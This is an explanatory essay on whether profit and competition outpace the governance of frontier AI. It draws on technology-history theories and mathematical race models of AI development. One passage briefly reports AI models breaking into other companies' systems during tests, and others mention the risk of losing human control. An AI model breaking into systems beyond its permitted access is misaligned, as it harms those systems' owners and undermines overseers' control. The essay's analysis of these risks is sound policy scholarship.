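# Whether Commercial and Scientific Incentives Outpace the Governance of Advanced AI

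## The claim and its parts

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance covers the means of steering or restraining AI development: laws, regulators, technical standards, treaties, legal liability, and enforceable company rules. Many people think that the pursuit of profit and knowledge drives technology forward whatever the consequences, and that law and oversight come too late to change much. This view is older than today's AI. In 2016 the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration explained his agency's trouble with drones by saying that "innovation moves at the speed of imagination" and government moves at the speed of government, as Adam Thierer, a policy researcher who favours light regulation, recalled in The Bridge (2018).

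In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the same complaint about AI. He wrote that AI "is advancing at a lightning pace" while policy "moves very slowly", Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also worried that the first policy measures were "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

By the end of 2026, several heads of AI companies were asking for limits on their own industry. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all spoke out within hours of one another on 30 November, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amodei wanted Congress to require risk assessments and audits, and to let the government block the training or release of a model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI proposed to stop building.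 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen, who are columnists, summed up the eleven weeks since Amodei's previous appeal as "no new laws, no real enforcement". That description fits Congress better than the states, since California already had a law on advanced AI, SB 53.

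A reader could take this episode as proof of the claim, as evidence against it, or as lobbying. Part of the trouble is that the claim runs together four propositions, each of which needs its own test:

1. Profit and curiosity push AI development on even when developers know of the risks.
2. Governance moves more slowly than the technology.
3. The gap between them does serious harm.
4. Nobody can close the gap.

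A person can accept some parts of the claim without the others. Thierer agrees that governance is slow but thinks this is mostly good, because it leaves inventors free to improve people's lives. Amodei also agrees that governance is slow and considers the gap dangerous, but he is drafting legislation, so he presumably thinks it can be closed.

### Hard law, soft law and frontier AI

Hard law is legally enforceable. Under the European Union's data protection regulation, for example, a company can be fined up to 4% of its global revenue (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, 2025). Soft law covers standards, codes and pledges that no court or agency enforces directly. The Bridge article also lists industry best practices, agency guidance, workshops, and negotiations among companies, officials and outside groups. Thierer and two co-authors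 argued that soft law was already the main way the United States governed emerging technologies.

Soft law is attractive because it can be written and revised without waiting for a legislature, but its penalties are its weak point. A professional association can expel a member who breaks its code or damage the member's reputation, but Currie and colleagues doubt that either threat deters much misconduct where the commercial stakes are high. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, in which they promised to police themselves, is soft law. It therefore does not shorten the governance lag, which is the time between a technology's use, or the first good evidence of its harm, and the first binding rule that addresses it. Governance would appear much faster if pledges were counted as well as binding rules.

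Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. The press uses the label loosely. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* applied it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but also to Nvidia, which is better known for the chips the others use to train their models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, a company that waits a few months can lose its place, and a law that binds only one country's companies leaves close competitors abroad free to continue.

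### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of a technology to change faster than the rules that apply to it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant described it in 2011, with robotics and biotechnology among his examples, and argued that successive waves of technical change were reaching society at an exponential pace. Two years earlier, the writer Larry Downes had similarly argued that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally.

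In *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Tekla Emborg applies Marchant's argument to AI and illustrates the technology's speed with user numbers. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram took two and a half, and ChatGPT took two months. These figures measure how fast a product spreads, which is a poor guide to how fast its abilities or dangers grow. They still matter for lawmakers, because a product may have millions of regular users before the first hearing.

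Thierer gives three causes of the problem. First, inventors combine cheap and improving components (chips, sensors, cloud computing) into new products, and the components keep getting cheaper. For example, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from over $100 million to under $1,000 in about two decades. Second, the public wants the products, and once people rely on them, politicians find it hard to take them away. Third, American officials patch old rules with new ones until the rules are too tangled to adapt. Only the first cause is technological. The other two are political and can differ from one country or decade to the next, so his account gives less support than it might seem to the idea that the gap is permanent.

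Currie and colleagues also argue that the risk of a general-purpose AI system depends on how people use it. A chatbot poses little risk when it answers customers' questions, but the same chatbot may pose a high risk when somebody uses it for mental health advice. A regulator who sorts products into fixed risk classes will therefore misjudge some of them, even if the list of products is up to date.

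David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, set out what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, lawmakers can change it easily but cannot fully predict its effects. Once it is in wide use, they can see the effects, but businesses and habits have grown up around it, so change is slow and expensive.

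The European Union's AI Act shows both halves of the dilemma. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and wrote it for AI systems with specific purposes. According to Verfassungsblog, the proposal did not define general-purpose AI. By the time negotiators came to add a definition in late 2023, companies already had products on the market, and industry lobbied to keep foundation models (the large models on which others build applications) out of the law. Legislating faster would not have solved the problem, because even if the EU had adopted the Commission's text within a month, the law would have left a gap when ChatGPT appeared.

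Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He recommended a kind of trial and error in which societies introduce technologies in small steps, keep designs flexible and decisions decentralised, and limit the damage from mistakes while they learn. His advice assumes that somebody can keep the steps small, which is hard when competing companies decide how large the next one will be.

### Three senses of "outpace"

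When people say that AI outpaces governance, they may mean that the rules come later than the technology. They may mean that regulators have fewer staff, less technical knowledge, and less money than the companies they oversee. Or they may mean that governance has little effect on what companies build. These problems often occur together, but each can occur alone.

In a small example from outside AI, a reporter asked Peter Marks, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration's centre for biological products, what he meant to do about hundreds of "rogue" clinics selling stem cell treatments. Marks replied that the agency did not have "the bandwidth to go after all of them at once", according to The Bridge. He was describing a shortage of enforcement capacity rather than a missing law. Someone who compared only the dates of rules and inventions would have counted this case as a success, even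 though many of the clinics stayed open.

Italian authorities banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns within months of its release, so they had the power to act and used it promptly. If their response fell short, it did so in its effects. The ban was temporary, and its speed does not show how much it changed ChatGPT or later models.

Effect is the hardest of the three to judge for frontier AI. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, or a halt. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from December 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims that Anthropic wrote one such framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps a separate one that it treats as its real policy. If so, the law is in force and the company complies with it, but a different policy guides the company's decisions. Mowshowitz is a critic, and a milder reading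 is that the company may be holding itself to more than the law demands. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture also concerns effect. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's rules and that firms with many small custom models cannot. If he is right, even a prompt and well-staffed regulator might restrain the wrong companies.

### What would count against each proposition

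Developers' conduct could refute the claim that profit and curiosity push development on despite known risks. It would be strong evidence against the claim if a developer learned of a danger and, with no law requiring it, gave up a good deal of money or much of its lead, without a rival simply taking its place. Anthropic's announcements of November 2026 offer evidence for both sides. The company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next, although its CEO, Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. Reuters, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, connected the shorter wait with pressure from investors and competition between companies.

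Competition may not always work against caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, grants that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom", but he also wants companies to compete on safety. In his November essay, he explains that when recruits choose a company for a responsible practice, its rivals take an interest in the practice. Financial records, mathematical models of competition and staff testimony can help show which tendency is stronger, though people who say that competition prevents them from slowing down have an interest in being believed. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*, that each company "and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The everyday claim leaves out this rivalry between countries, which could keep development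 going even if the profit motive and scientific curiosity both weakened.

The evidence on whether governance moves more slowly consists of timelines for AI and for law, along with the record of earlier technologies. Binding rules that applied before a technology came into wide use, or soon after the first good evidence of harm, would count against the proposition. Much depends on which rules the observer counts. The American judge Frank Easterbrook argued in 1996 that general legal principles can deal with new technologies and that lawmakers should not write special laws for each one. Currie and colleagues think this approach is inadequate for AI, because the systems are opaque and can behave in ways their makers did not expect. But Italy acted against ChatGPT on privacy grounds, without a special law on AI, so an observer who ignores general law altogether will overstate the lag.

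Showing that the gap does serious harm requires evidence that a prompt rule would have prevented an injury at an acceptable cost, not just that a rule came late and an injury occurred. Long lags with little damage would count against the proposition, and so would cases in which competition or lawsuits solved the problem without the rule. As an example of competition doing so, Thierer writes that while the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft dragged on, Firefox and Chrome became serious competitors to Microsoft's browser with no help from regulators. The dates do not fit his account very well, because Microsoft and the government settled in 2001 and the two browsers came out in 2004 and 2008, so the settlement may have helped them. For frontier AI, the record of harm is short. It includes AI models that broke into other companies' systems during tests, as Scripps News' *Anthropic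 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* recounts, but the worst dangers that developers describe, such as the loss of human control, are still forecasts. Assessing those dangers therefore has to rely more on historical cases and expert judgment than is ideal.

The boldest of the four propositions is that nobody can close the gap. Some of its defenders rely on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. Others point to practical obstacles, such as the ease with which a company can move to a country with looser rules. The employees' statement of July 2026 gives the proposition little support. Its signatories wrote that the world "today" lacks the tools to pace progress across the frontier, but they were asking governments to help build those tools. Verfassungsblog sets out two ways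 to close the gap, faster oversight and slower development, and a government could pursue both. Evidence could come from trials of faster oversight and from past technologies that governments restrained. A single success would show that such a gap can be closed, but it would be weak evidence about AI if the technology had one producer or developed over decades. A closer test would be a case in which governments restrained several competing producers in more than one country while the technology was still improving quickly and promised large profits.

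## Arguments that technology cannot be held back

People who think that nobody can close the gap between technology and governance give different reasons. Some are technological determinists, who think that inventors merely carry out technology's own logic. Others accept that people could refuse a technology but expect anyone who did to lose out to competitors. A rule that binds every competitor would help if the trouble is competition, but no rule would help if the determinists are right.

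Mechanize, a start-up that wants AI to automate all work, argues bluntly that technology cannot be held back. In a rebuttal for the Cosmos Institute, Luke Drago lists the company's four claims: people discover the "tech tree" (a chart of which inventions make others possible) rather than forge it, they do not control the path that technology takes, full automation is inevitable, and full automation is desirable. Drago complains that the company uses inevitability to excuse its own decision to speed up technologies with harmful effects. He may well be right, but that would not make the company's claims false, and the older arguments behind them need separate answers.

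### Technique and the fixed order of machines

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the strongest version of the argument in *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954. He used "technique" to mean any method worked out rationally for the sake of efficiency, including office administration and propaganda as well as machines. He argued that when people in any field compare the available methods, one turns out to be measurably the most efficient. People then have no real choice but to use it, because anyone who prefers another method on moral or aesthetic grounds falls behind. In his account, each new technique also creates problems that people solve with more technique, so the whole grows although nobody plans it, and governments that try to direct the process end up adopting its methods.

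Ellul's argument is weakest where it moves from "most efficient" to "no real choice". Whether a method is efficient depends on its purpose and on how its drawbacks are weighed. The fastest AI model may not make the fewest dangerous mistakes, and nobody can say whether it is more efficient than a slower, safer one without first deciding how much those mistakes matter. Courts and legislatures help decide that. Ellul could reply that they will always give harm little weight because they want growth too, but this is a claim about politics that may be true in one country and false in another.

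Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, partly agreed with Ellul in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He accepted that people often adjust their aims to suit their tools, which he called "reverse adaptation", and that large technical systems work only if society meets their needs. A power grid, for example, needs steady fuel, trained staff and political protection. But he thought this happened because people had stopped noticing the choices they were making, like sleepwalkers, and not because machines had a will. He suggested that people disconnect some systems for a while to learn how far they depended on them. Paying attention in this way could give people back some control, though their dependence would still be hard to undo.

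The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, made the narrower and easier-to-test claim that the technology of production advances in a fixed order, so that no society can reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity. As evidence, he argued that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that inventions rarely leap ahead. For example, nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. He also thought many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

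Heilbroner attributed the order in which technologies appear to two constraints, knowledge and industrial skill. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but only as a toy. Many centuries later James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder, and a steam industry was impossible until metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders accurately.

He conceded that this fell well short of proof, and he knew of no empirical studies on the question. Even taken at face value, his evidence shows only that inventions have prerequisites, which set the earliest date a society could build something but not the latest. Large language models could not have come before powerful chips and huge amounts of digital text, but that does not mean that somebody had to build them as soon as both existed. Simultaneous discovery is better evidence of inevitability, since it suggests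 that stopping one inventor would achieve little. It may also mean that many people were chasing the same reward.

Determinists also claim that technology shapes society, but Heilbroner was more cautious about this claim. A factory needs workers who keep strict hours at one site, and managers to coordinate them, whoever owns it. But the United States and the Soviet Union had similar technology and very different governments. Heilbroner recommended "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James. If he was right, a society that adopts advanced AI will have to reorganise its work in some ways, but it can still choose who owns the technology and what the law requires of its owners.

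### Competition as the mechanism

Why would people who would rather not have a technology adopt it anyway? The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed an answer in 2015, which he called military-economic adaptationism. It does not require anybody to want the technology, and its steps are simple:

1. States, companies and other groups compete for security, territory and wealth.
2. Some technologies, and the ways of organising people that go with them, give an advantage to the groups that adopt them.
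3. Groups that decline them lose ground, until rivals conquer them, buy them or frighten them into copying.
4. In the long run, the technologies still in use are mostly the ones that helped groups to compete.

Christopher Bertram's *International Competition in Historical Materialism* makes a similar argument about whole cultures. A culture may adopt its institutions for religious or political reasons, but better technology raises its chance of surviving a conflict. Bertram claims only a better chance, because a natural disaster or an incompetent general can ruin an advanced society too.

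Some historical evidence supports the determinist view. *Rise of the War Machines* analysed military technology in pre-industrial societies around the world over almost 10,000 years. World population, the links between regions, and enabling advances such as ironworking and horse riding strongly predicted changes in military technology, while the size of a particular state and the sophistication of its government played no major role. However, weapons are the most favourable case for determinism, because a society without them can lose everything in one war. The study is also a poor test of restraint, because having a sophisticated government is not the same as trying to hold a weapon back.

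Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders who fear attack or coercion by other countries enact policies that speed up the adoption of new technology. The structure of the international system affects how strongly countries compete, so the pressure on governments to enact such policies can ease as well as grow.

Dafoe's mechanism depends on strong competition and a technology that gives a real advantage, and it works best for large groups over long periods. Where competition is weak, because a country is remote or has a powerful protector, people can do without a technology for generations. Competitors can also deliberately weaken the competition through a treaty or an authority they all obey. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raises this possibility against Mechanize in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He concedes that humanity is not very coordinated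 now, but he sees a trend towards deliberate action on a larger scale and argues that a civilisation capable of it could choose which technologies to develop. For AI, that trend would have to reach rivals such as the United States and China while the technology is still developing.

It is harder to judge whether AI gives a real advantage. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, argue that the most profound military effects come from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, rather than from narrow ones such as aircraft carriers. AI is plausibly a general-purpose technology like electricity, so a country that refused it altogether could expect to fall behind. But the same comparison weakens the case for haste. Electricity took decades to transform factories, and countries gained from it by using it widely, which they could not have achieved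 just by building generators a few months before their rivals. AI can also harm its owner, and a company that loses control of its own model gains nothing from having built it first. Leaders act on the advantage they expect, and if they are wrong, competition may correct them only after the damage is done.

The mechanism is weakest for small groups and short periods. Amish communities in Pennsylvania can do without cars and avoid conquest because they live in a country that has cars and tanks. Conquest and economic decline tend to be slow, whereas current arguments about AI law concern the next few years. Dafoe thinks that determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales. Someone who follows one invention closely sees accidents and choices, while someone who compares civilisations over centuries sees them converge.

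Companies fail faster than states do, so competition may shape AI developers within years, especially if their leads are as short as Amodei estimates. But a government can slow every company in its country at once by changing the law, and states have no government above them that could do the same. Dafoe's mechanism therefore supports fears about rivalry between countries more than fears about the profit motive.

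### The completion conjecture

Some people expect a technology to arrive eventually even without fierce competition. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will gain every important basic capability that could come from a technology allowed by physical laws and material constraints. He reasoned that if nobody funds one line of research, somebody may reach the same capability by another route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected line so easy that "even a tiny effort" succeeds.

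Bostrom gave two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be possible in principle but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while other research continued. A permanent worldwide ban on some kind of AI would be an example of the second.

The proviso concerns science and technology as a whole. If governments stopped only AI research, work on chips, mathematics and the brain would continue and would make AI easier to build. This is a serious problem for a permanent ban, because inspectors who could begin with a few giant data centres might later have to watch ordinary computers. But a ban that eventually failed would still have delayed AI, and the conjecture doesn't limit how long that delay could be. Because the conjecture gives no date, it is also nearly impossible to refute, since its defenders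 can always say that a missing technology is still to come.

Bostrom limited his claim to important basic capabilities, but some summaries are broader. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry, extends it to all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. Bostrom also thought that people could recognise technology's great influence on history without accepting any strong form of determinism. He wrote that one might believe that, if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution would come at a different time and place, or a slow trickle of inventions would replace it.

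People who gain a capability need not use it. Its consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on law and culture, on the choices of individuals and institutions, and on chance. Bostrom suggests that some long-range outcomes can be easier to predict than near-term ones, just as an observer may not know where a traveller will be after one hour but know that she will have arrived after five. Laws on AI mostly concern the near term, which is the harder period to predict in this comparison.

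### Choice, momentum and law

Historians who have closely studied the origins of technologies generally regard them as social products that democracies can control, according to Merritt Roe Smith in *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994). Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman helped found one such school of thought with their 1985 collection *The Social Shaping of Technology*. Its members argue that designers usually have several workable options, and that money, politics and culture influence which one they choose.

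Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker illustrated a related view with the bicycle. Athletic young men of the 1870s liked the high-wheeled bicycle partly because it was dangerous, while many women and older riders wanted something safer, and the low bicycle won only after years of competition between designs. AI developers face comparable choices, such as whether to build general agents or narrow tools. The example is not conclusive, because the low design did win nearly everywhere and a determinist can say that it was simply the better machine.

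The historian Thomas Hughes reconciled the two positions by arguing that society shapes a technical system while it is young, but that the system becomes steadily harder to redirect as it acquires factories, trained engineers, investors and dependent customers. He called this technological momentum. In an early study he described how German chemical companies built up costly plant and expertise in high-pressure chemistry, looked for new uses for them, and eventually made petrol from coal with the support of the Nazi government.

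Hughes's theory resembles the Collingridge dilemma but puts more weight on investment and careers. Momentum of that kind can fade if money and people move elsewhere, and it builds up at different rates in different parts of an industry. Chatbots already have hundreds of millions of users and enormous data centres behind them. Using AI models to build their successors is a newer practice, so by Hughes's reasoning it should be easier to shape.

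Another objection is that law creates many of the incentives. A patent lets an inventor charge for an invention because the state forbids others to copy it. Company law lets investors back a risky venture and lose no more than they put in. Liability law determines whether a firm or its victims pay when a product does harm, and so whether a dangerous product is profitable. If a legislature made AI developers pay for the damage their models caused, caution would be more profitable, even without any rule about how to build a model. The effect would be weaker for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth, since limited liability would leave the victims to bear the remaining losses.

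Although Heilbroner believed that machines develop in a fixed order, he gives some historical evidence for this objection. In his account, no institution systematically directed inventors towards production until a market system based on private property emerged. Technical change then came to look like an impersonal force, especially because laissez-faire ideas discouraged governments from cushioning its effects. Rewards also influenced which inventions took hold. Manufacturers in France and later England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method did not catch on because it lacked government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Heilbroner concluded that technological determinism is mainly a problem of one historical era, in which technical change is rapid and the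 agencies that might guide it are "still rudimentary".

All this shows that governments can alter the incentives, but not that they will do so in time. Heilbroner thought that a socialist economy bent on maximum production would feel the same pressure. Scientists are curious and generals are afraid under any system of property. Governments also cannot write their rivals' patent laws, and people who have made fortunes under an existing law will fight to keep it.

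### Societies that took other paths

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, concludes in *No True Scotland* that technology can develop along more workable paths than people assume, though not an unlimited number. If there were only one path, societies that developed separately should have ended up with much the same tools, and Maas points to some that did not. Cahokia, for example, became a complex and hierarchical society in North America without a writing system.

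Maas's title plays on the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which somebody protects a generalisation by declaring that the counterexamples do not count. He thinks determinists do this when they dismiss premodern societies as not really technological. He tries several definitions of a technological civilisation, and none clearly separates the societies that qualify from those that do not. If the test is monumental building, the Neolithic farmers who raised Silbury Hill in England pass, since the mound is comparable in age and volume to the pyramids of Giza. A test based on what survives favours people who built in stone. The Kushan people built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar in the second century, and fire destroyed them completely.

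The best reply is that capitalism changed how technology develops. In a later essay that Maas quotes, Heilbroner argued that an "economic force field" guides technical change under capitalism, so historians can say much more about its path in the nineteenth-century United States than in ancient China or Rome. Maas answers by citing the historian Peter Perdue, who argued that agrarian societies were far from static and that industrialisation began less abruptly than people once thought. Slow change may help the historian, because the effects of one invention have time to show before the next arrives. Maas adds that scholars still disagree about what made the Industrial Revolution possible. Candidates include coal, population, the printing press and a "culture of improvement", so nobody can say with confidence which earlier societies were heading towards it.

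Maas argues persuasively that these societies belong in the evidence, but they may be weak evidence about AI. Isolation probably explains part of their variety, and *Rise of the War Machines* found that links between regions strongly predicted changes in military technology. Today's AI companies read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and buy chips from the same few suppliers, which makes it harder for any of them to keep to an unusual path. Societies that held back from a technology they knew of and could have had would be a closer comparison. Maas has been collecting such cases too, and his preliminary list of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned held about 160 candidates. He cautioned that many of them still needed much more analysis.

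### Eventually and now

If the completion conjecture is true and competition eventually overcomes every refusal to build it, somebody will build very advanced AI at some point. Three further claims each need their own evidence: that it must be built this decade, that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google must build it, and that they must do so by training ever larger general-purpose models and using them to develop the next ones.

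The date depends heavily on money. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Dafoe co-wrote, estimates that "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. This figure is the product of three yearly growth factors, rounded down from about 11: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. If investment stayed level and the other two factors held, growth would fall to 4.5 times a year, and five years of gains would take about eight. The real delay would probably be longer, because investment also pays for research on algorithms. Genewein and colleagues do not know whether obstacles will slow or halt progress. They leave legal constraints out of their forecasts but acknowledge that these will matter greatly.

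A delay is valuable only if people use it well. Researchers could learn more about how to control AI models and legislators could write better rules, but everyone would also wait longer for the benefits. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay that favours building AI, stresses this drawback and predicts that campaigns against self-driving cars will cause deaths by keeping a safer technology off the roads, but it also insists that "the way we get there matters".

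Who builds advanced AI and how they build it could have longer-lasting effects than a delay. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues speculatively that advanced AI could make some early choices very hard to reverse. New technologies have often disrupted existing power structures. A civilisation that had already invented nearly everything it could would lose that source of change, and whoever held power then might keep it. If so, the completion conjecture is a reason to care about who builds advanced AI first and under what rules.

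## Mathematical models of development races

The argument that competition forces technology on people leaves unclear how much competition it takes and whether developers who understood the danger would still give in. Economists study such questions with mathematical models. They specify what each developer wants and can do, then work out what it would choose if it expected its rivals to reason the same way. A model can therefore show that certain incentives are enough to make developers abandon caution, but not whether real companies have those incentives.

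The simplest model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers can each race or take care. Each would most like to race while the other takes care, and would least like to take care while the other races. Each would also rather they both took care than both raced. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had taken care.

People who want their own side to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, rely on this dilemma, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The paper rejects their reasoning because racing may bring smaller gains than they expect and makes the other side more likely to race. If that is right, racing is no longer always the better choice, and the dilemma no longer applies.

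### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) treats safety as a matter of degree, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer is either careful or not. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

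A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is the team's "enmity" towards the rival. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it has to consider when the runner-up would be tempted to undercut it:

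1. If the runner-up lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s and the runner-up then gets 1 − e. The runner-up's expected payoff is s(1 − e).
2. To win instead, the runner-up must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Its chance of success, and so its expected payoff, is then almost s − d.
3. Undercutting does not pay as long as s − d is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

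The leader therefore chooses s = d/e, or complete safety if d/e is greater than 1. This is the formula in the paper.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. The runner-up then expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win and at most 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 if it lowers its own safety level enough to win, so it gains nothing by doing so.

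Everyone in this race knows about the danger and wants to avoid it. When enmity is 0.4, an agreement on complete safety would raise the leader's payoff from 0.5 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.3 to 0.6. When enmity is 1, the race is most dangerous, but the runner-up gets nothing with or without the agreement, so it has no reason to sign.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the average danger by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum means skill matters more than risk-taking, which makes the race safer. The table applies their formulas to a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1.

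| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. One exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

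The race is also more dangerous when teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, than when they know none. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows no one's capability has less reason to take such a large risk. Which of the two kinds of knowledge is more dangerous can vary. When enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

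*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a more recent model that supports the finding about the number of competitors. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Merging firms improves welfare in the model in some circumstances, which creates a conflict for regulators who also want to prevent monopolies.

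### Firms that bear only part of the harm

Companies may also move too fast without racing anyone. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Waiting is valuable because society learns more before it commits itself.

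A sector should switch to the technology once the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on the chance that a disaster strikes soon, the chance that the sector is then stuck with the technology, and the lasting damage if it is stuck. A private firm makes the same calculation but counts only the damage it would pay for itself, so it switches too early.

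In one example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot give it up. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster would lower the chance that the technology is disastrous from 20% to about 8%. Under these assumptions, society should take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully if its quality grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

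A more capable technology should spread more slowly, because it does more damage when people misuse it and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result holds only if the potential damage is large. If a sector would lose less in a disaster than the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Public and private interests can differ widely. If a disaster would cost four times a sector's output and the firm would bear half of that cost, the paper's equations imply that society should wait about 40 years to adopt the slower-growing technology, while the firm would switch after about 29. A tax equal to the harm that the firm ignores would remove the difference. A government could also ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Either policy needs a regulator who knows roughly where the harm would fall.

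Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, which favours delay. If people learn mainly through use, waiting teaches them little, so Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people how to use the technology safely, but add that it might also increase the risk. Their model also concerns firms that adopt a technology, so it applies less to dangers that arise while a developer is still training an AI system, before any customer has decided whether to buy it.

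### How much risk growth could justify

A society might reasonably accept some danger from AI if AI makes people much richer, and Jones (2023) calculates how much in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of human extinction. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. He puts the current American ratio at about six, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000.

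In Jones's model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. People should stop using it when a year of life becomes worth ten times their annual consumption, up from six times at the start. How long that takes depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If the coefficient is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not start at all, because the ratio of growth to risk is five, which is already below six. Jones admits that these yearly risks are "completely made up".

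In a second version of the model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt AI. With a coefficient of 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for growth of 10% a year. Even infinite consumption would raise this limit only to 7.1%, because rich people gain so little from more money. If AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit would be 29%.

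Jones asks what a single decision-maker should do on everyone's behalf, but the race models suggest that competing teams would act differently. The 50% risk in the milder worked example is higher than all of these limits when the coefficient is 2. A society could therefore want advanced AI and still want its developers to take much more care than competition allows.

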